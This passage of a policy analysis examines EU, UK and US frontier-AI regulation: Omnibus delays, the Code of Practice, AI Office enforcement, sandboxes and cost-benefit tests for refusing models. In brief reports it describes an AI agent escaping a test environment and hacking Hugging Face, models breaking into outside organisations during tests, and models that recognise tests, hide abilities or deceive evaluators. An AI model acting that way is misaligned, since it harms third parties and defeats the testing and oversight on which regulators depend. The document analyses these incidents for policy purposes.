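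The Commission made its first big retreat in February 2025, when it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. This would have moved part of the burden of proof from victims to developers. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to hold back a model that may be unsafe.

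A newer EU law on defective products partly makes up for the loss. It covers software and gives injured people some of the same help, but it does not cover discrimination. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. In an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability.

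American officials also pressed for lighter rules. On the day the Commission announced the withdrawal, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing its draft guidance for frontier developers.

That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused. In September, Draghi asked it to pause only the high-risk rules. He thought the first parts of the Act had taken effect without major complications. The law that was eventually adopted also delayed mainly the high-risk rules.

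### What the Omnibus delayed

The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The law was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Without it, most of the high-risk rules would have applied within a week.

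| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
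| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for high-risk systems will have effects long after 2027. A system that goes on sale before the new deadline does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling identical copies. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore remain exempt for as long as anyone uses it. But the makers and users of public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030.

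Lawmakers also lightened some duties. Companies now only have to take measures that help their staff understand AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. Fewer AI components in products will count as high-risk, because lawmakers excluded those that serve only convenience or efficiency and would not endanger anyone if they failed. Most AI in machinery will come under machinery law instead.

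The Omnibus left the duties and enforcement powers for frontier models in place. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare while lawmakers were still negotiating, noted that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. But both sets of rules can apply to the same system. If an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, the model's developer must manage systemic risks now, while the Act's high-risk standards for the ranking tool do not apply until December 2027.

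The Omnibus made the AI Office stronger in one respect. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. When it investigates these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The new powers apply to the systems, not to the underlying models, though evidence about a chatbot may well reveal something about its model.

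### What a developer shows before release

Article 55 describes a developer's duties only in broad terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

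A signatory with a systemic-risk model must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept. Before release, it assesses four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its tests must limit the chance that the model hides its abilities or deceives the testers, and it must normally involve independent outside evaluators. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It explains this judgement to the AI Office in a "Model Report", which is close to a safety case.

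Under the Code, the developer of the doubtful model would have to explain why ten days of outside testing were enough and how it had accounted for the model sometimes recognising the tests. But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and judges whether the model meets it. The full report is due by launch day, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim version first, so the AI Office may still be reading the argument for release when customers are already using the model.

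Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on decisions about what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers do not have to disclose these as decisions. Two developers could report the same test results even though one stopped testing as soon as the results looked good. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would let officials compare one company's choices with another's without dictating how companies make them.

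The first of the Code's three drafts, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research as systemic risks in their own right. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers could choose whether to consider discrimination. The final version requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but not to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in every case. It covers automated AI research as an ability that can contribute to other risks.

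Civil society groups blamed industry lobbying for the change on discrimination. Lobbying may have contributed, but the third draft came out a month before the American letter that Bloomberg reported. A reasonable argument for the change is that discrimination depends mostly on how people use a model, which the high-risk rules cover. That argument weakened when lawmakers postponed those rules.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes and give them general validity across the EU. Lawmakers considered the power unnecessary, noting that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission can still assess whether a code is adequate, and signatories can rely on an adequate one to show that they comply. But the Commission has lost one possible way to apply the Code to companies that declined to sign.

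### The AI Office's first four months

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill, as AISI still does. Earlier that year OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the cyber risks of Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that a Commission spokesman had promised the EU would get access to Mythos after August if needed.

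The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that it requested information from more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

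By then it had two serious incidents to look into. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, but Commission officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told them privately before the news became public.

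In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that mentioning a recall in connection with actual incidents was new. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting.

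The AI Office sent further questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model.

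The exemption for testing before release may be one reason. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. But if the developer later releases the model in Europe, the Commission can surely ask what the escape revealed about its risks, since the developer must assess those risks to sell the model lawfully.

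Staffing is another concern. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the enforcement powers began. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, though it cannot block anything. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but only within the normal EU budget process, so it does not guarantee any new posts.

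The Omnibus could give the same staff more work. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a chatbot or another AI system, the office must say within four months whether it will act. It has no such deadline for investigating a frontier model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that a busy office will prioritize tasks with deadlines over those without.

### Did economic worries hold the Commission back?

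The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. According to Uuk's summary, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. This is some of the most direct evidence that economic aims influence the Commission, though it concerns new rules and the general pace of work more than decisions about particular models. Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

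Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. By comparison, sending questions to 30 companies within three weeks was quick. The Commission had no powers over AI models before August, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and nobody can show that the simplification drive made it more lenient.

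European competitiveness can even be a reason to enforce the Act. Fortune (2026) describes the new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. Most frontier developers are American, so a restriction would mainly reduce foreign companies' sales and might help Mistral. It would also deprive European businesses of tools that their American rivals could still use, when Draghi wanted those businesses to adopt AI faster. Whether an official concerned with competitiveness favoured a recall might therefore depend on whether they gave priority to European AI developers or to the businesses that use AI.

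### Are simpler rules easier to enforce?

The Commission's case for the Omnibus is strongest on the high-risk rules. Without technical standards, companies could not know exactly what to do, and inspectors would have struggled to prove that they had broken the rules. Many countries were also not ready to carry out inspections. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Applying the rules on time might therefore have created a lot of paperwork while doing very little to protect people.

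Virkkunen argues more broadly that regulation which supports innovation builds the trust it depends on. This is hard to reconcile with Draghi's claim of an unavoidable trade-off. Virkkunen's argument may hold for clear standards and a single supervisor for chatbots, which could help both companies and inspectors. It is less convincing for the exemption of systems launched before the new deadlines, which saves companies money but leaves inspectors with power over fewer systems.

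When the Commission proposed its wider package of digital changes in November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Many of their objections concerned data protection, and lawmakers also added new bans on abusive images. But the critics had a point about the AI Act, because governments and standards bodies had missed their own deadlines, and the people the high-risk rules were meant to protect, such as job applicants, now have to wait for that protection.

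A year later, groups concerned with frontier AI asked EU leaders for stronger enforcement rather than stricter law. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made the request in an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about test results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission already has the legal power to do most of this, but 40 people could not check many models thoroughly when developers release new ones every few weeks.

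## Can sandboxes and temporary waivers free AI from safety rules?

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial of a new product, sometimes with certain rules suspended for a limited time. It applies to a few companies, whereas the EU's Omnibus postponed rules for all of them. Most existing schemes cover uses of AI, such as drafting legal claims, and do not change the duties of frontier model developers. However, the broadest powers now proposed in London and Washington might also allow waivers of safety rules for frontier models, though neither the UK nor the US federal government has made such rules.

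### Advice, leniency and suspension

In an advisory sandbox, regulators explain how the existing rules apply to a product. A company that breaks a rule during the trial has still broken the law.

Some regulators also promise to be lenient. The FCA, the financial regulator that opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, can give a company a letter saying that it will take no enforcement action if the company keeps to agreed terms. The rule is still law, so a customer harmed when the company breaks it may be able to sue.

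The strongest sandbox design suspends the rule itself. Britain does this in the Digital Securities Sandbox, where the Bank of England and the FCA let companies trade and settle digital securities under temporarily modified legislation.

Suspending a safety rule can shift the burden of proof from the developer to the supervisor. Suppose a law required developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Advice would leave that requirement intact, and leniency would reduce the penalty for ignoring it. If a minister suspended the requirement, a developer with inconclusive evidence could go ahead, and the supervisor would need a reason to stop the trial.

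The case for sandboxes is that, without them, officials with inconclusive evidence must either approve or refuse, and either decision could be a mistake. A small trial might settle the question without much risk or expense. Its results are also a better basis for changing a rule than guesses about what would happen without the rule.

### A body with a higher risk tolerance

The British plans go back to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers in January 2025. Clifford doubted that individual regulators had enough incentive to promote innovation on the scale ministers wanted. If they didn't, he suggested, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". This body could issue pilot licences that "override sector regulations" and would take on liability for all the related risks, according to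 the passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Such a body could make a sector regulator's refusal almost irrelevant. Suppose the medicines regulator refuses any diagnostic tool with more than a 1% chance of serious failure, while the new body accepts up to 5%. A company whose tool has a 3% chance would apply to the new body. The effective threshold would rise to 5% without any change to the medicines regulator's mandate.

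Transferring liability to the state would also affect which tools companies sell. If a tool would earn its maker £1 million and has a 3% chance of doing £50 million of harm, the expected harm is £1.5 million. The company would not sell the tool if it had to pay for the harm, but it would if the state had taken on the liability. The new body would have its own financial reason to refuse the tool only if ministers made it pay for the harm out of a budget it cared about.

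Clifford wanted to try the idea on a small scale first, and only if regulators failed to promote innovation without it. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, took the plan to mean that an overcautious regulator might lose some of its functions to a bolder body. Fear of this loss might lead a regulator to approve more products even if ministers never created the body.

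DSIT's *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence published in October 2025, proposed a milder version. The Lab would suspend rules for selected companies, but injured customers would keep all their usual rights to redress, so liability would not pass to the state. The department offered two models. Under one, each sandbox would have a lead regulator, which would presumably apply much the same threshold as before. Under the other, which is closer to Clifford's idea, central government would run the Lab, with regulators on an oversight committee. The department expected a central Lab to draw on AISI's intelligence about advanced AI, so AISI's findings would inform a body whose job was to get products into use.

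### How ministers would suspend a rule

One of the department's examples is hospital scans, which British radiation law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting. AI can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it cannot legally do the job alone. The UK government reported in the King's Speech notes that AI outperforms 78–90% of radiologists on "certain prediction tasks". This is encouraging, but it does not show that AI can do the whole job.

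The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026) explains how such a trial would work under the planned Regulating for Growth Bill. First, somebody identifies a law that obstructs a product. Ministers then legislate to create a sandbox for that problem, and only then can companies apply to join. Each sandbox has its own eligibility rules, but every applicant must offer something genuinely innovative.

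The company and its supervisors next agree on the scope and safeguards. They might confine the AI to chest X-rays at two hospitals and have a radiologist re-read one scan in five. The company then tests the product on real patients, monitored by supervisors, who can pause or stop the trial if risks emerge. After the trial, the government evaluates the results and decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law, which would apply to everyone.

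That last decision needs much more evidence than the decision to start. If the AI reads 3,000 scans without a serious mistake, supervisors can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 1,000. If hospitals then used it for a million scans, it could make as many as 1,000 serious mistakes and still be consistent with the trial result. A longer trial could narrow the range, and supervisors could compare the AI with radiologists, who also make mistakes. But no trial of practical length could measure a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that a frontier model enables a catastrophe.

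The department was considering making both the trial and the permanent change through secondary legislation, which Parliament can reject but can rarely amend. Eleonor Duhs, a lawyer who led Britain's negotiations on EU data protection law, objected in IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI Growth Labs proposal* that ministers could suspend a law for a trial and then make the suspension permanent with very little scrutiny. The department argues that without a quick route, participants would face a "cliff-edge" when the trial ended, and their competitors would still be bound by the old rule. Both points are fair, but by the end of the trial a company would be selling the product and a minister would have championed the trial, so each would want to call it a success.

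### Is safety a red line?

DSIT promised that the law would specify "red lines", rules that no trial could suspend. In the main text of the call for evidence, the intended red lines include safety provisions, consumer protections, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But question 15, which asks the public about red lines, leaves out safety.

The omission of safety could be a drafting slip, since the question only gives examples. In March 2026, though, Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords for confirmation that safety obligations would be a red line. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is weaker than a red line, because ministers could still suspend a safety rule and put something else in its place. The King's Speech notes two months later listed protections for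 consumers, workers and human rights, but again did not list safety separately.

Ministers may have avoided saying plainly that all safety rules will stay in force because that would rule out most of what they want to try. The requirement for a radiologist is a safety rule, as are many of the rules on ships and medicines. Ministers probably need to suspend some safety rules and keep others, in which case they should say how they will choose.

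Responsible AI UK, a research programme, suggested in its response to the call for evidence that safety standards must stay intact where irreversible harm is possible. Read strictly, this would forbid the radiology trial, because a missed cancer can kill. A more workable version would protect any rule whose suspension could cause irreversible harm on a large scale or to people outside the trial. It would allow the radiology trial but exclude a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

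Ministers had not settled the matter by June. When asked whether the government would publish a response to the call for evidence, Narayan said only that further details would come "shortly" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

### The Lab that exists

The Lab that ministers launched on 8 June 2026 is purely advisory. According to Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*, it "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law". The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* page also rules out a "safe harbour or letters of comfort", so participants get no promise of leniency. The Lab started with legal services, and four regulators take part, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. About a dozen participants were to join for nine months from November, bringing questions about matters such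 as client confidentiality.

A Lab of this kind cannot lower a safety standard, but it may still bring products to market by showing companies that a rule they feared does not apply to them. Any type of organisation with a British presence can apply, though not every scheme is this open in practice. According to a comparison of 16 AI-related sandboxes, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), little is known about how accessible sandboxes are to innovators outside the market.

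Responsible AI UK also worried about "risk washing", where a product looks safer because officials were involved with it. The government says that joining the Lab is not an endorsement, but customers may miss the distinction. Rose (2026) reports in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that ministers recently praised four AI legal services as good for access to justice, three of them unregulated. The government did not present them as members of the Lab, and much legal advice in England needs no licence. But a customer could easily take a minister's praise to mean that somebody had checked the advice.

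### What happens when a regulator doesn't answer?

The EU's sandboxes mainly offer companies protection from fines. Under the AI Act, a company agrees a plan with a national authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for setting up these national sandboxes. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal also included an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office would run for the AI systems it supervises.

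The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. If the national authority doesn't answer an application within 30 days, the company may normally treat the test as approved. One condition is that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which limits the damage from a test approved by default.

The American proposal goes further. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let an AI company ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation. The company would choose the rule, whereas in Britain ministers would. The agency responsible for the rule would normally have 90 days to object, after which the science office would presume the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the head of the science office, who could overrule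 the agency. The science office's role would be similar to that of Clifford's body with a higher risk tolerance.

A presumption of this kind favors the applicant when officials are unsure. An agency with few AI experts might still be unable to tell after 90 days whether a waiver would be dangerous. Most licensing laws would make the applicant wait, but under the SANDBOX Act the agency would have to object in time, and defend its objection on appeal, to keep its own rule in force.

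Utah and Texas run state schemes. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates agreements that can reduce fines or give a company time to fix a violation before the state punishes it. One agreement, announced in January 2026, let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. In Texas, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish an approved participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. Texas cannot waive its bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves.

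| Scheme | Who decides | Time limit | Effect of silence | Who is liable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's central body (idea) | The body, over sector regulators | Not specified | Not specified | The body |
| UK advisory Lab | Government picks participants, regulators advise | About nine months | No rule changes | Company |
| UK planned powers | Ministers create each sandbox | Fixed for each sandbox | Not yet specified | Company, under the 2025 proposal |
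| EU sandbox | Usually a national authority | Depends on the project | No approval | Company |
| EU real-world test | National authority | Six months, plus six | Usually approval after 30 days | Company |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Agency, then White House on appeal | Two years, renewable to ten | No objection presumed after 90 days | Company |
| Utah | State AI office and relevant agencies | One year, plus one | No agreement | Company |
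| Texas | State technology department and relevant agency | Three years, extendable | No approval | Company |

Liability gives a company less reason to be careful if the possible harm exceeds everything it owns, because the company cannot pay more than that.

### What the financial sandbox shows

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from the one run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues examined whether joining it helped fintech companies raise money. The FCA chooses promising applicants, and accepted only 24 of 69 in its first round, so a simple comparison with other companies would exaggerate the effect. Cornelli and colleagues instead compared companies already in the sandbox with similar ones that would join in later groups. Companies raised about 15% more capital after joining, and their chance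 of raising any rose by about half. The effect was larger for small and young companies, whose prospects investors find hardest to judge.

DSIT expected companies in the AI Growth Lab to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. It cited an OECD report but didn't explain the calculation. A company that would have raised £1 million without a sandbox could expect well over £6 million on DSIT's estimate, compared with £1.15 million on Cornelli and colleagues' estimate.

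The department also cited the FCA's results, including a 40% faster route to market, as evidence for sandboxes that modify statutes. But the FCA's main sandbox can relax only the FCA's own rules, and it mostly offers advice, leniency and restricted licences. Its success therefore supports sandboxes that leave statutes unchanged at least as strongly.

None of these figures measures safety. Investors fund companies they expect to be profitable, and a product that shifts its risks onto strangers can be very profitable. To find out whether a sandbox was safe, researchers would need to compare complaints, customers' losses and compensation at participating companies with those at similar companies outside it, and keep doing so for years after the trials ended.

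### A legal tool and a published model

Supervisors can run a trial with little risk when they can limit a product's use and withdraw it. For example, a legal-advice tool overseen by a solicitor might enter a sandbox to help up to 400 customers recover unpaid debts of no more than £10,000 each. If it lost every case, the customers would lose at most £4 million in claims, plus legal costs, which an insurer could cover. The supervisors could switch the tool off the same day and would know which customers to compensate.

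Suppose a developer in a sandbox publishes the weights of a frontier model, and 10,000 people download them in the first week. In the sixth week, supervisors discover that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. They end the trial, but the 10,000 copies still work, and their owners can remove the safeguards with some further training. Every British assurance about sandboxes depends on the power to stop a trial at any time, but that power would give almost no protection in this case.

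A developer can withdraw a model that stays on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but it can't undo any help the model has already given to criminals. For the doubtful model in the first section, a trial with a few hundred vetted customers could be a sensible alternative to both refusal and full release. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 worked much like this. But such a trial adds a restriction to an otherwise unrestricted release, which is the opposite of waiving a safety rule.

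### Which waivers could reach frontier models?

The advisory Lab does not suspend any rules, and under the state schemes a state can waive only its own, so neither can remove a national safety duty. The EU's national sandboxes protect companies from fines by national authorities for their AI systems, but the separate duties on frontier models, which the Commission enforces, continue to apply.

The SANDBOX Act could reach further, because it covers federal regulations in general. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and the Commerce Department wrote its safety standards as regulations, a developer might be able to ask the White House to waive them for up to ten years. Congress would have to exempt the standards from such waivers to be sure of preventing this.

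Baroness Lloyd told peers that the Growth Lab was separate from questions about superintelligent AI, and Britain has no frontier safety duty yet for ministers to suspend. But the planned powers cover any legislation that is "acting as a blocker to innovation and growth", and DSIT expected global AI developers to apply. If Parliament adopted the business committee's proposal to require safety evidence before release, a developer could call that requirement a blocker. Whether ministers could then suspend it would depend on the red lines in a bill they have not yet published.

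A waiver for an application can also weaken the oversight of a frontier model without suspending any duty on its developer. DSIT suggested, for example, a sandbox for "agentic AI in professional services". If ministers suspended a rule that a qualified person must approve each step, they would remove someone who might notice the model misbehaving. They could partly compensate by requiring the company to keep full records of the model's actions and share them with AISI, whose scientists could then study its behaviour in ordinary use.

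## How would a cost-benefit test change the evidence needed to refuse a frontier model?

Even if no minister could waive a frontier safety rule, officials would still have to decide how much danger justifies refusing a model. Under a cost-benefit test, they estimate what the public would gain from the model and what it might lose, and refuse it if the expected loss is larger. Governments that want growth tend to like such tests because they make regulators count the benefits of a blocked product. But the test doesn't in itself require strong evidence of danger, because even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a refusal.

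### The break-even probability

Suppose releasing a model would bring the public a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with a loss of *L*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, so officials should refuse the release when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. Equivalently, they should refuse when *p* is greater than *B*/*L*, the break-even probability.

If a model offered a benefit of £2 billion and risked a loss of £1 trillion (both figures are invented), the break-even probability of disaster would be 0.2%, or one in 500. Officials who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% would expect a loss of £1 billion and should approve the model. At 0.5%, the expected loss would be £5 billion and they should refuse it, even though 199 out of 200 such models would have caused no disaster.

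A growth mandate could give the benefits more weight in this calculation. If ministers told officials to value economic gains at one and a half times their face value, the £2 billion would count as £3 billion and the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. Britain's gross disproportion test gives extra weight to harm instead, and a factor of ten would cut the probability from 0.2% to 0.02%.

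### One failure in a thousand trials

Officials have to infer the true probability of disaster from tests. If testers could release a model in 1,000 separate copies of the world, and one release ended in disaster, the best single estimate of the risk would be 0.1%. That is below the break-even probability, so officials who relied on it would approve the model.

But the true risk could easily be higher or lower than one disaster in 1,000 runs suggests. Suppose the law gives the developer the burden of proof and requires 95% confidence, a common standard in statistics. The developer must then show that the risk is below 0.2%. The results rule out only risks above about 0.47%, because at that level testers would still see no more than one disaster about 5% of the time. Officials therefore refuse the model.

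Now suppose the regulator has the burden of proof and must show, with the same confidence, that the risk is above 0.2%. One disaster in 1,000 runs would not be enough for the regulator either, so it would have to approve the model. Even if the risk were exactly 0.2%, testers would see at least one disaster about 86% of the time. The regulator would need six disasters to refuse the model, because five or more would occur by chance slightly over 5% of the time at that risk.

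The table shows how many failures in 1,000 trials would lead to a refusal under each rule.

| Rule | Ordinary benefits (break-even 0.2%) | Benefits weighted by 1.5 (break-even 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety | Refusal even with none | One or more |
| Officials use the best estimate | Three or more | Four or more |
| Regulator must prove danger | Six or more | Seven or more |

In this example, the burden of proof matters far more than the weight on growth. Moving the burden from the developer to the regulator raises the number of failures the regulator needs to refuse the model from zero to six, and adding the weight on growth raises it to seven. A much heavier weight would have a larger effect, but ministers would have to multiply the benefits by about 2.4 before a developer with one failure could prove its model safe enough.

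A pure cost-benefit test has no burden of proof and does not require 95% confidence. Officials would average all the failure rates they consider possible, weighting each by how likely they think it is. If they initially treated every rate as equally likely, one failure in 1,000 trials would give an average of about 0.2%, almost the same as the break-even probability. The average would be lower if they had initially assumed that disasters were very rare, so even this neutral test depends on what officials believed before they saw the results.

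### Why real tests are different

Testers can give an AI model tasks, but they cannot observe in advance what would happen after its release. If a model complied with one dangerous request in 1,000 and people sent it a million, it would comply with about 1,000. Perhaps none of those would lead to a disaster, because most of the people asking would lack the skill or equipment to cause one. Officials would have to estimate several further steps, with very little data, to get from a failed test to a probability of disaster.

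The tests are also not independent of each other, because all runs of a model share any flaws left by its training. If a particular phrasing defeats the model's safeguards, it may do so nearly every time, but 1,000 tests that never use that phrasing won't reveal the problem. Skilled testers look for weak points instead of sampling requests at random, so the failure rate partly reflects their skill. And if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as the doubtful model in the first section might, more tests of the same kind would increase officials' confidence without strengthening the evidence.

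Ten days of testing therefore cannot produce a percentage to compare with 0.2%. Officials can still calculate the break-even probability and check whether any reasonable estimate of the risk exceeds it. Suppose experts' estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If the break-even probability is 0.2%, or one in 500, every expert should favour approval, and officials need not settle who is right. If the possible loss were £100 trillion, the break-even probability would be one in 50,000, and the decision would depend on which experts were right.

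### The value of waiting

Officials can often wait for more evidence before deciding, and waiting is most valuable when they could not undo a release. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of the model in the example, and officials put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Immediate release would bring a benefit of £2 billion and an expected loss of £1 billion, so the model passes the cost-benefit test by £1 billion.

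Three more months of tests would cost the public £200 million in lost benefits but would catch four out of five dangerous models, with no false alarms. The benefit would fall from £2 billion to £1.8 billion, and the expected loss would fall from £1 billion to £200 million. Waiting would therefore be worth £1.6 billion, £600 million more than immediate release. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the tests would catch more than one dangerous model in five. If benefits are weighted by 1.5, the lost benefits count as £300 million, and the tests would have to catch more than three in ten.

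*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions to adopt AI, draws on economic research showing that a firm should generally want more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment. By the same reasoning, a regulator should hold back a model that only just passes the test if useful evidence is on its way.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also warns against treating every delay as valuable. A company that only waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business, whereas a pilot project teaches it this and leaves the larger decision open. A regulator likewise gains little by postponing a decision without commissioning further tests. A limited release to vetted customers would often teach officials more, provided the developer could end it. Officials should also count any deaths a delay causes among its harms.

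### What if a rival offers the same model?

Developers often argue that a refusal achieves little when customers and criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. If that is true, officials should count only the difference their refusal makes. The break-even probability is then the benefit that refusal would forfeit, divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster were otherwise certain.

If a close rival to the model is available, refusal forfeits less benefit and puts a smaller loss at stake. Suppose most customers would switch, so refusal would forfeit a tenth of the benefit, or £200 million. If it also removed a tenth of the danger, the loss at stake would be £100 billion and the break-even probability would still be 0.2%. A developer who says that refusal would barely reduce the danger, because people can use another model, should usually accept that it would barely reduce the benefits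 either.

The argument is stronger when a country that refuses a model loses much of the benefit but removes little of the danger. If Britain refused a model and lost half the £2 billion benefit, but reduced the danger by only 5% because the model remained on sale abroad, the break-even probability would rise to 2%, ten times the original figure. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risks, but also that doing nothing would leave Britain with few ways to protect itself.

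A rival model may also take some time to appear. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people then have reason to acquire it. A refusal mostly delays this spread, so its value depends on what people do in the meantime, such as repairing software the model could attack. The rival-model argument is weakest for the first model with a dangerous ability, because no rival yet exists, and it grows stronger with each model that follows.

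The argument that refusing a model achieves little because other countries will approve it can be self-fulfilling. If ten governments each approve a model because they expect the other nine to, all ten approve it, even though they might all have preferred to refuse it together. A single regulator can't solve this problem, but it can check whether another model already has the same capabilities. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable, officials could have given both models the same code and published what each found.

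### How judges overturned an asbestos ban

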